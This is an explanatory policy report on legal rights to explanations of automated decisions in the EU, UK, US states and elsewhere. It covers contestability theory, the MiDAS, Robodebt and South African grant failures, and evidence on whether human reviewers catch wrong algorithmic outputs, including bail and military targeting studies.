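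For other models, the draft looks stricter than the Court of Justice. The judges thought a counterfactual might be enough to explain a credit profile, and anyone who can rerun a neural network on altered data can produce one. The regulator cites research finding that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. A bank could use the judgment to argue that the draft requires too much. Courts would decide, since guidance doesn't bind them.

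The regulator took comments until 26 May 2026 and planned to publish the final guidance later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, its workshop notice for the privacy conference CPDP.

Some organisations may not comply with the existing rules. In October 2026 the regulator reported on 29 debt-collection agencies. Some of them search the internet, including social media, for information about debtors and then calculate the chance of recovering the debt. The regulator found that some decisions involved no human and thought that unlawful automation was probably widespread in the industry, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). The agencies' trade association said it couldn't judge whether the sample was typical of its members. Debtors who don't know that an algorithm has scored them are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

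### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR clearly gives people a right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if the decision is fully automated. If a lender's employee really considers each application before refusing it, the lender can argue that it doesn't owe the applicant this explanation.

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if a human makes the final decision. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending, so Article 86 also covers some criminal justice tools that the GDPR doesn't. The decision must have legal or similarly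 significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right it gives, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar right. That may be too pessimistic, because many organisations keep a human in the process. A more serious weakness is that an explanation of the system's "role" need not reveal how it works. A lender might say that a low score was the main reason for a refusal without saying what lowered it. It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before the EU's postponed testing duties for these systems begin in December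 2027.

### Loosening Article 22 in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could make the decision. The proposal would remove this argument by allowing automation even where a human could decide. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission was abandoning the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

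National governments seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the changes appear to be missing from a compromise text circulated in the Council, where the governments negotiate. The Council of the EU (2026) was still revising its text in late May. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

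Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has already loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

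The reform makes explanations more important, because people who can no longer object to automation itself have to identify a fault in the particular decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account. The regulator, the ICO, consulted on guidance for the new rules until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

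The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 15, but people refused credit have had a right to reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

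These reasons can be very brief. The lender must name the factors but need not say how or why each one counted against the applicant. A notice citing her income need not state the figure the lender had on file, though it might prompt her to ask for it.

Choosing the principal reasons is also hard if the model is complex. In the loan example, SHAP attributed none of the decision to income under one choice of baseline, so a lender relying on that chart would leave income out of its stated reasons, even though it had recorded income wrongly.

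In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons for its decisions. A year later it added that a lender may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if the real reason is different. The bureau probably wouldn't press the point now, since in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents and announced that it was reducing enforcement. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulations, which make no exception for complex models.

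### State laws on automated decisions

Job applicants have no comparable federal right to reasons, but some states have begun to address this with their own laws. Colorado passed the most ambitious one in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, relies mainly on disclosure. It drops the duties to assess a system's impact and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

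Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, a wider test than the GDPR's "solely". After an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and tell the person how to get more information, correct their data and ask for a human review (Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The security company Bright Defense (2026) puts the deadline at 30 days and the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

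As with Article 86, a rejected applicant may learn little from a description of the technology's role about why it rated her badly. The attorney general must clarify the required disclosures by the day the law takes effect. Until 2030, he must give an organisation 60 days' notice and a chance to correct the violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

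California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that also bind businesses from 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. A business must notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain its logic and how the business used its output to decide. People can often opt out, although a business may offer an appeal to a human instead. California requires more detail than Colorado but covers fewer decisions, because its rules exclude recommendations that a human properly reviews.

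Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025. Since July 2026, people there have been able to question the result of profiling that led to an important automated decision and to learn the reason for it, but only where this is feasible. A company with an opaque model will presumably argue that it is not feasible. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice has refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

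| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | When | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that decides, or a scoring company if others draw strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | General information beforehand; individual explanation on request, normally within a month | An authority or court may limit disclosure to protect trade secrets or other people's data |
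| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or rights | On request; start date unclear | Critical infrastructure; restrictions in other laws; cases where EU law already gives the right |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation that decides | Information about the decision and how to challenge it | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In force | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
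| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific principal reasons | A refused applicant | Normally within 30 days of a complete application, or of a request for reasons | No need to say how or why a factor counted |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The organisation using technology that materially influences the decision | The decision, the technology's role and the person's rights | Anyone with an adverse outcome | Within 30 days, from January 2027 | Technology without material influence |
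| California's privacy rules | Businesses whose technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The logic and how the business used the output | Consumers, including job applicants | Notice before use; explanation on request, from January 2027 | Trade secrets and security information |
| Connecticut's privacy law | Companies that use profiling for important automated decisions | The reason for the result | The person profiled | On request, since July 2026 | Only where feasible |

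## What a person needs to contest a decision

Someone who knows why a lender refused her may still be unable to get the refusal reversed. Suppose the lender in the earlier loan example tells the applicant that it would have approved her with debts of $10,000 instead of $12,000. She can use this for *recourse*, which means changing her circumstances to get a better decision next time, and might spend months paying off $2,000. But the refusal was wrong, because the lender had recorded her income as $27,000 when she earns $34,000. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence of that mistake.

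Huang and Grote point out that recourse and contestation usually require different information. Recourse depends on facts that a person can change, whereas a complaint about discrimination may depend on the person's race or age. Advice on recourse also assumes that a lender and an applicant want the same thing. In a dispute their interests conflict, and if the lender chooses which counterfactual to show the applicant, it can pick one that reveals no mistake.

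### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues start from something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe, such as whether an applicant will repay. Let y be 1 if she will and 0 if she won't. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y, so that the lender approves people who would repay and refuses people who wouldn't. Nobody can check this on the day of the decision. The lender therefore estimates the probability of repayment from recorded facts and approves anyone above a threshold, τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability, given the person's true facts x:

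approve if P(y = 1 | x) > τ, otherwise refuse

The actual decision can depart from this rule because the model estimates the probability badly or the recorded facts are wrong.

Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. An applicant earns $34,000 and owes $12,000, and 85% of people with that income and debt repay, so approving her would be epistemically correct. But the lender's model is given an income of $27,000 and estimates a 70% chance of repayment, so the lender refuses her, which is epistemically incorrect. If she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck.

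"Normative" here refers to the decision-maker's own aims, whether or not they are morally good. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation. In a negotiation, a lender that wants to lend to everyone likely to repay has its own reason to reverse a mistake. The definitions don't help someone who thinks an 80% threshold is unfair, or that the training data reflect past discrimination.

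### Why explanations prove so little

Freiesleben and colleagues rank four grounds for contesting a decision, from strongest to weakest.

| Ground | What it means for the applicant | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Important facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The refusal does not follow from her true facts | Wrong records, or equally good models that disagree |
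| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some file similar to hers | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some file similar to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

A decision tree trained on German credit data illustrates the lower levels. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people expect two such similar applications to get the same answer. If they are right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval, so the lender could accept the criticism and refuse both.

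LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant, meaning that asking for more money raised the estimated chance of repayment. This seems backwards, but every decision may still be correct even if the estimates are bad. If the approval threshold is 50%, the true probability of repayment is 55% and the model's estimate is 90%, the estimate is badly wrong but the approval is still right. A pattern that seems wrong may also be reasonable, as when a lender approves an 18-year-old and refuses an otherwise identical 17-year-old who is too young to sign the contract.

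The tree is an extreme case because the researchers let it grow without limiting its size. Its predictions were correct about 68% of the time, while approving every applicant would have been correct about 70% of the time. The example therefore illustrates the logic well but is little evidence of how often real lenders' models behave so strangely.

The argument also concerns only the standard for reversing a decision, which Huang and Grote distinguish from the lower standard for triggering a review. If a model refuses a loan but would approve a slightly larger one, that seems to meet the lower standard, since it gives someone at the lender good reason to review the decision.

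### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different decisions about the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision her facts warrant, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares, provided that the recorded facts are right and the lender had no good reason to prefer one model.

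The 40% is the chance that a model picked at random from the 100 would approve her, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If her facts warrant a refusal, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the lender's. The split does show that her result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model. That is a strong reason for a person to look at her case, and a weaker one for simply approving the loan. A unanimous refusal would not prove the decision right either, because all 100 models might refuse her based on the same wrong income.

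She has a much stronger case if the lender's records are wrong. If she produces payslips for $34,000 and the model approves her once the lender corrects the figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To show this, she has to see the recorded facts, which may include things she never supplied, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name. She also needs a way to rerun the model, because not every mistake changes the result. If she really earned $29,000, correcting her file would still leave her below the lender's limit.

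Now suppose the file is accurate and she does earn $27,000, but her sister, who has large savings, has guaranteed the loan. The model has no input for guarantees. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like the guarantee *overruling evidence*, because the refusal follows from the facts in the model but not from all the facts available. They prove that considering more facts never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses them in the best possible way.

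Loan officers may not meet that standard. Applicants will mostly submit evidence that helps them, and an officer who takes every letter at face value could make more mistakes than the model alone. The model also can't estimate how much the guarantee matters, so the applicant has to persuade a person. Some applicants will have no evidence to submit, such as one who would repay only because he is going to win the lottery.

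Huang and Grote give a medical example of the same problem. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual that he would be at lower risk if he weren't vegan would show him which pattern to dispute, but he would have to know a good deal about diet and anaemia to recognise that the pattern doesn't apply to him. Even if he showed that it doesn't, the prediction could still be right, since thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

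### Letting people test the model

Mistakes in records are more or less random, so nobody can know in advance which counterfactual would reveal one. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, changing only an applicant's race or only her sex makes no difference, but she would have got an interview as a white man. With five characteristics there are 31 combinations to test, and each additional one roughly doubles that number.

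One proposal would let affected people query the model several times, choosing for themselves which changes to the input to test. Queries would have to be limited because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or extract private information from it. A caseworker would help choose the queries, as a doctor asks a patient with unexplained headaches about habits the patient would not think to mention.

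*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a more detailed procedure. After an adverse decision, people would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model used, and could then make up to 50 queries. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person. In Stewart's invented example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, though Maria doesn't automatically get an interview. The employer could argue, for instance, that the job requires recent training, and an independent adjudicator would decide.

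The loan applicant might need only one query. If she entered her true details and the model approved her, she would know that something in her file was wrong, even if the lender had never shown her the file.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those with a result, people who had obtained some evidence about the system's behaviour succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without such evidence in 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that this doesn't show that access to evidence causes success, since lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove. One person also coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted plaintiffs as having access if they could make specific, testable claims, which tends to put strong cases in the access group. The totals differ between tables, and a dispute about LinkedIn's salary estimates appears in the text as a case with access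 but in the case list as one without. The numbers are too weak to support the proposal, so it has to rest on the argument that people need a fair chance to produce evidence.

### Gaming, cost and the burden on the person

People could use test access to cheat. An applicant who discovers that an income of $30,000 leads to approval might claim to earn that much. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system. Stewart adds that trained testers have used paired applications to detect housing discrimination in the United States since 1968, and the predicted abuse has not occurred.

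The limit on queries protects the whole model better than it protects a single cutoff. By halving the range each time, someone can locate an income threshold between $0 and $128,000 to within $1,000 in seven queries. This matters little for a loan, because the lender can ask for payslips. It matters more when nobody checks the inputs. In fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn, which could increase inequality over time.

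Companies could also cheat by making a model behave fairly only during tests, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise companies that treat test queries differently from ordinary ones.

Stewart estimates the cost from disputes over American credit reports. There are about 8 million a year at $5 to $10 each, for a total of $40 million to $80 million, which is small for an industry with 200 million customers. But correcting a credit report probably costs less than storing old models, running test queries and judging the results. Reporting predictive multiplicity would also require lenders to train many models instead of one. In reply, Freiesleben and colleagues question whether a decision-maker should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it.

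The burden on the affected person may be the hardest objection to answer. Most people don't know what to test, and the housing tests rely on trained testers rather than ordinary tenants. Stewart proposes that organisations run 10 to 15 standard queries covering characteristics such as race and age, explain the results in plain language, and refer difficult cases to publicly funded experts. The person would still have to know about the decision and ask for the test.

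### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. One method was to spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked in March and claimed benefits in January appeared to have hidden a job. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. If the person didn't reply within ten days, the agency treated the silence as fraud. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. A person accused of wrongly taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

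Many people learned of the fraud findings against them only when the state seized their money. Their lawyers brought a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It later reviewed about 62,800 findings and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Of the findings the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. In a separate case, claimants eventually won a $20 million settlement.

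An explanation listing the weekly wages on file would have let many claimants spot the mistake, but only if it reached them. The same is true of access to the data or the model. Appeals were little use to people who first heard of the accusation after the deadline. The agency could have found the problem much more easily. With an error rate of 85%, checking 20 findings by hand would have turned up about 17 mistakes.

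### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, involved a similar mistake on a larger scale. As described earlier, it spread a fruit picker's yearly income over fortnights in which she had earned nothing. The government used the scheme to claim about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without a legal right to the money, and collected about A$751 million.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the scheme relied on wrong facts because it replaced people's real fortnightly earnings with an average. Payslips could prove this, but the government expected welfare recipients to find documents that were often several years old. Explanation and data access therefore helped only those who had kept their records, and the scheme continued.

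Winning an appeal didn't stop the scheme either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt. The government kept using the method and didn't challenge his ruling in a higher court, where a defeat would have bound it in other cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people couldn't rely on them. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton sued, and the government recalculated her debt as zero. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A royal commission investigated the scheme and reported in 2023.

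Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail. A person may not know the reasons for a decision, may be unable to test them, may have nowhere to appeal, may face a reviewer without clear standards, or may win without getting the error corrected. Robodebt is an example of a sixth failure, in which an agency corrects the error for everyone who complains but keeps making it in other cases. To prevent this, a successful appeal would have to oblige the agency to check other files for the same error.

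### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes how the government automatically checked applicants against bank accounts and official databases. One test was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit, even though the money could be a loan or belong to someone else. Some databases were out of date, which probably made unemployed people look employed.

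The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the grant's target group. Gaffley reports that 16 million received it at first but only 5.6 million in 2022, after new regulations made applications online-only and treated many automated results as final. Some of the more than 10 million fewer recipients may have found work or had other income, so the drop isn't a count of errors. But a test that counts a borrowed R500 as income will predictably exclude people entitled to the grant.

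Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, but the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote. He warned that a government victory could put digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards.

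If the notice had identified the deposit, an applicant could have answered that it was a loan, but someone would also have had to consider her answer. Appeals, too, could only be made online, which made them hard for people without internet access. Paying a lawyer would rarely have made sense, since a year of grants comes to R4,440. A working appeal would probably have helped more here than in Australia, because each applicant knew what the deposit was for. But with millions of applicants, it would have been far cheaper to stop counting every deposit as income than to hear appeals.

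### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Explanations may also lead fewer people to appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes an experiment that researchers at the school and Trinity College Dublin ran with 859 UK adults. Participants imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

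On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal averaged 5.26 when they got no explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. In their analysis, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

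UCD Smurfit School presents this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. That is good when the ruling is right, but a person who feels respected may also accept a wrong ruling that she could have had reversed. The published averages don't separate correct rulings from mistaken ones, and participants had no real case file to check what they read against.

A fall in appeals could therefore mean that people are challenging fewer wrong decisions, or that they are challenging more of them. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, 100 of them wrong, and 60% of people appeal when they get no explanation. If explanations reduce this to 45% for everyone, total appeals will fall from 600 to 450, and appeals against wrong decisions will fall from 60 to 45. But explanations might instead help people judge whether they have a case. If 70% of people with wrong decisions and 40% of the others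 then appealed, total appeals would fall to 430, while appeals against wrong decisions would rise to 70.

Studies of imagined rulings can't show which of these happens in practice, and research on real cases hasn't shown it either. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them. Such a study would need to count appeals and also re-examine a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed, some issued with explanations and some without, to see how many were wrong.

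## Whether human reviewers catch wrong outputs

Many wrong decisions are never appealed, so rules often rely on a person to check the system's output before it takes effect. This check protects the affected person only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong output and is willing to overrule it.

### What makes a review meaningful

In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced guidance on human intervention. The regulator says that intervention should not be merely symbolic, and warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. It says organisations should consider the people involved, the technology and its design, the process, and governance.

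A meaningful review requires five things. Suppose an employee has to approve the refusal of the loan applicant whose file showed an income of $27,000 instead of $34,000. He needs *time*, and 200 files in an eight-hour day would leave him less than two and a half minutes for each. He needs *information beyond the output*, such as her payslips, because he can't check the output if his screen shows only "refuse". He needs the *competence* to know what the model leaves out and the *authority to overrule* it. He must also face *no penalty* for overruling it, because he will soon learn to agree with the model if his manager requires a written justification only when he disagrees.

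Organisations and researchers who commented on a draft of the guidance wanted reviewers to be able to correct data and to know what to do when they have doubts, according to PPC Land (2025). Some also warned that reviewers may follow the system for some groups and trust their own judgment for others. The officials who checked Dutch childcare-benefit applications lacked one of the five conditions, because nobody told them why the risk model had selected an application.

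The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions don't apply if a human review counts as meaningful. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that agencies may select people for checks automatically, without a specific law, if they have first examined the risk of discrimination and a meaningful human review follows. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government considers this advice for the selection tools of the tax, benefits and customs services. Organisations therefore have an incentive to describe their reviews as meaningful, much as Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions.

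### Over-reliance and unwarranted rejection

A reviewer can make two opposite mistakes. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. The reviewer then acts on a wrong output, or misses a problem because the system raised no alert. *Unwarranted rejection*, often called algorithm aversion, means overruling a correct output.

Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

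The rate at which reviewers overrule a system can't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones, though agencies often cite it as evidence that the review works. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who overrules only those 100 has an override rate of 10%. A reviewer who overrules 100 correct recommendations and misses every error has the same rate.

| Reviewer | Recommendations overruled | Wrong ones overruled | Right ones overruled | Wrong decisions after review |
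|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Overrules at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both overrule 10% of recommendations, but the careful one removes most of the errors while the random one nearly doubles them. To tell them apart, an agency needs to measure the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves and the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrules. It can do this by mixing files whose correct answer it already knows with the reviewer's usual cases. Some commenters on the Dutch guidance similarly suggested control questions to prevent routine approval.

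Accurate systems may be the hardest to review. Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer checks 50 files a day, he will meet an error about once every 20 working days, and he may have stopped looking for errors by then.

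### The Dane County bail trial

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which began in 2017. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return.

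A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes also heard about the defendant's work and family. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the same data.

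| | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail required | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30%) | 232 (24%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The printout barely changed the overall share of defendants who had to pay bail, because the judge became harsher when the tool recommended bail and more lenient when it recommended release, and the two changes cancelled out. Even with the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail.

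Whether the decisions got better is harder to measure, because nobody can see how a defendant who had to pay bail would have behaved if released without it. Randomisation gets around this problem. Count a decision as wrong if the judge required bail from someone who would have returned to court anyway, or released someone who then missed court. Let r be the unknown share of all defendants who would return if released on a promise. The share of defendants from whom the judge needlessly required bail is r minus the share who were released and returned, so:

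error rate = r − (released and returned) + (released and missed court)

Because case numbers decided who got the printout, r should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Without the printout, 487 of 943 defendants were released and returned to court, while 218 were released and missed court, so the error rate is r − 28.5%. With the printout, 484 of 948 returned and 221 missed court, so the error rate is r − 27.7%, which is 0.8 percentage points higher. The same calculation for new crimes gives an error rate 1.7 points lower with the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate.

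The study also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have made more errors than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly because it would have required bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble. On balance, the judge was right to overrule it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though newer models might do better.

That is evidence that a person can correct a faulty recommendation, but it comes from one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases may also learn to decide the other half as the tool would recommend, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. With about 950 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. The calculation also treats both kinds of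 error as equally bad. Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes sufficiently harmful.

### Do explanations help reviewers?

Experiments give little evidence that explanations help reviewers spot errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

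One reason may be that explanations persuade people whether or not the output is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

Most of these experiments used laboratory tasks. The type of explanation probably matters too. For the loan refusal, seeing the recorded income next to the applicant's payslips would help a reviewer more than an attribution chart.

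### Soldiers who review targets

Critics of military AI often fear that officers will approve whatever targets a system suggests. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and asked participants to decide on simulated strikes. Some participants received information from the system and others from human intelligence officers.

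Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in one study were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information eliminated this difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

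After the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog, readers took the study to show that soldiers are sceptical of AI, that their scepticism grows with the stakes, and that explanations reduce it. This fairly summarises how soldiers treated the two sources, but it doesn't show how well they caught wrong targets. A soldier who approved every target, whoever suggested it, would show no bias towards AI in this comparison. Explanations that make soldiers more willing to approve the system's targets help only if those targets are correct. According to one reader's summary of the results on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. If so, a human check adds influences unrelated to the evidence about a target.

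Kahn and colleagues used a design better suited to finding mistakes. They had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. This shows whether advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, and whether people ignore advice that would have corrected them. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' training may be the reason, but the comparison can't prove it. Also, fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

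Neither experiment reproduces the pressure of a target quota or the fatigue of a long shift. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes press reports that officers in Gaza checked some targets for less than a minute, and suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue were all to blame. The Israeli military says analysts must investigate each suggestion independently, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. If the reports are right, the experiments reveal little about those checks, because even sceptical people need time to find a system's mistakes. Critics raised the same worry about speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio,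 2026). The worry is also relevant to the review of the target in the Iranian city of Minab.

### Does human oversight legitimise faulty tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they do more harm than good. The policies assume people can spot a system's mistakes, but the evidence suggests they mostly can't. A rule requiring human oversight therefore lets an agency adopt a faulty tool without fixing it, because the reviewer is supposed to catch its errors. When an error harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who didn't choose the tool and may have had two minutes to check its output.

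According to PPC Land, some of those who commented on the Dutch guidance had similar concerns, warning that involving a reviewer can make a system look legitimate while making it less accountable, and that individuals may take the blame for errors caused by an organisation's choices. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in combat, a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete.

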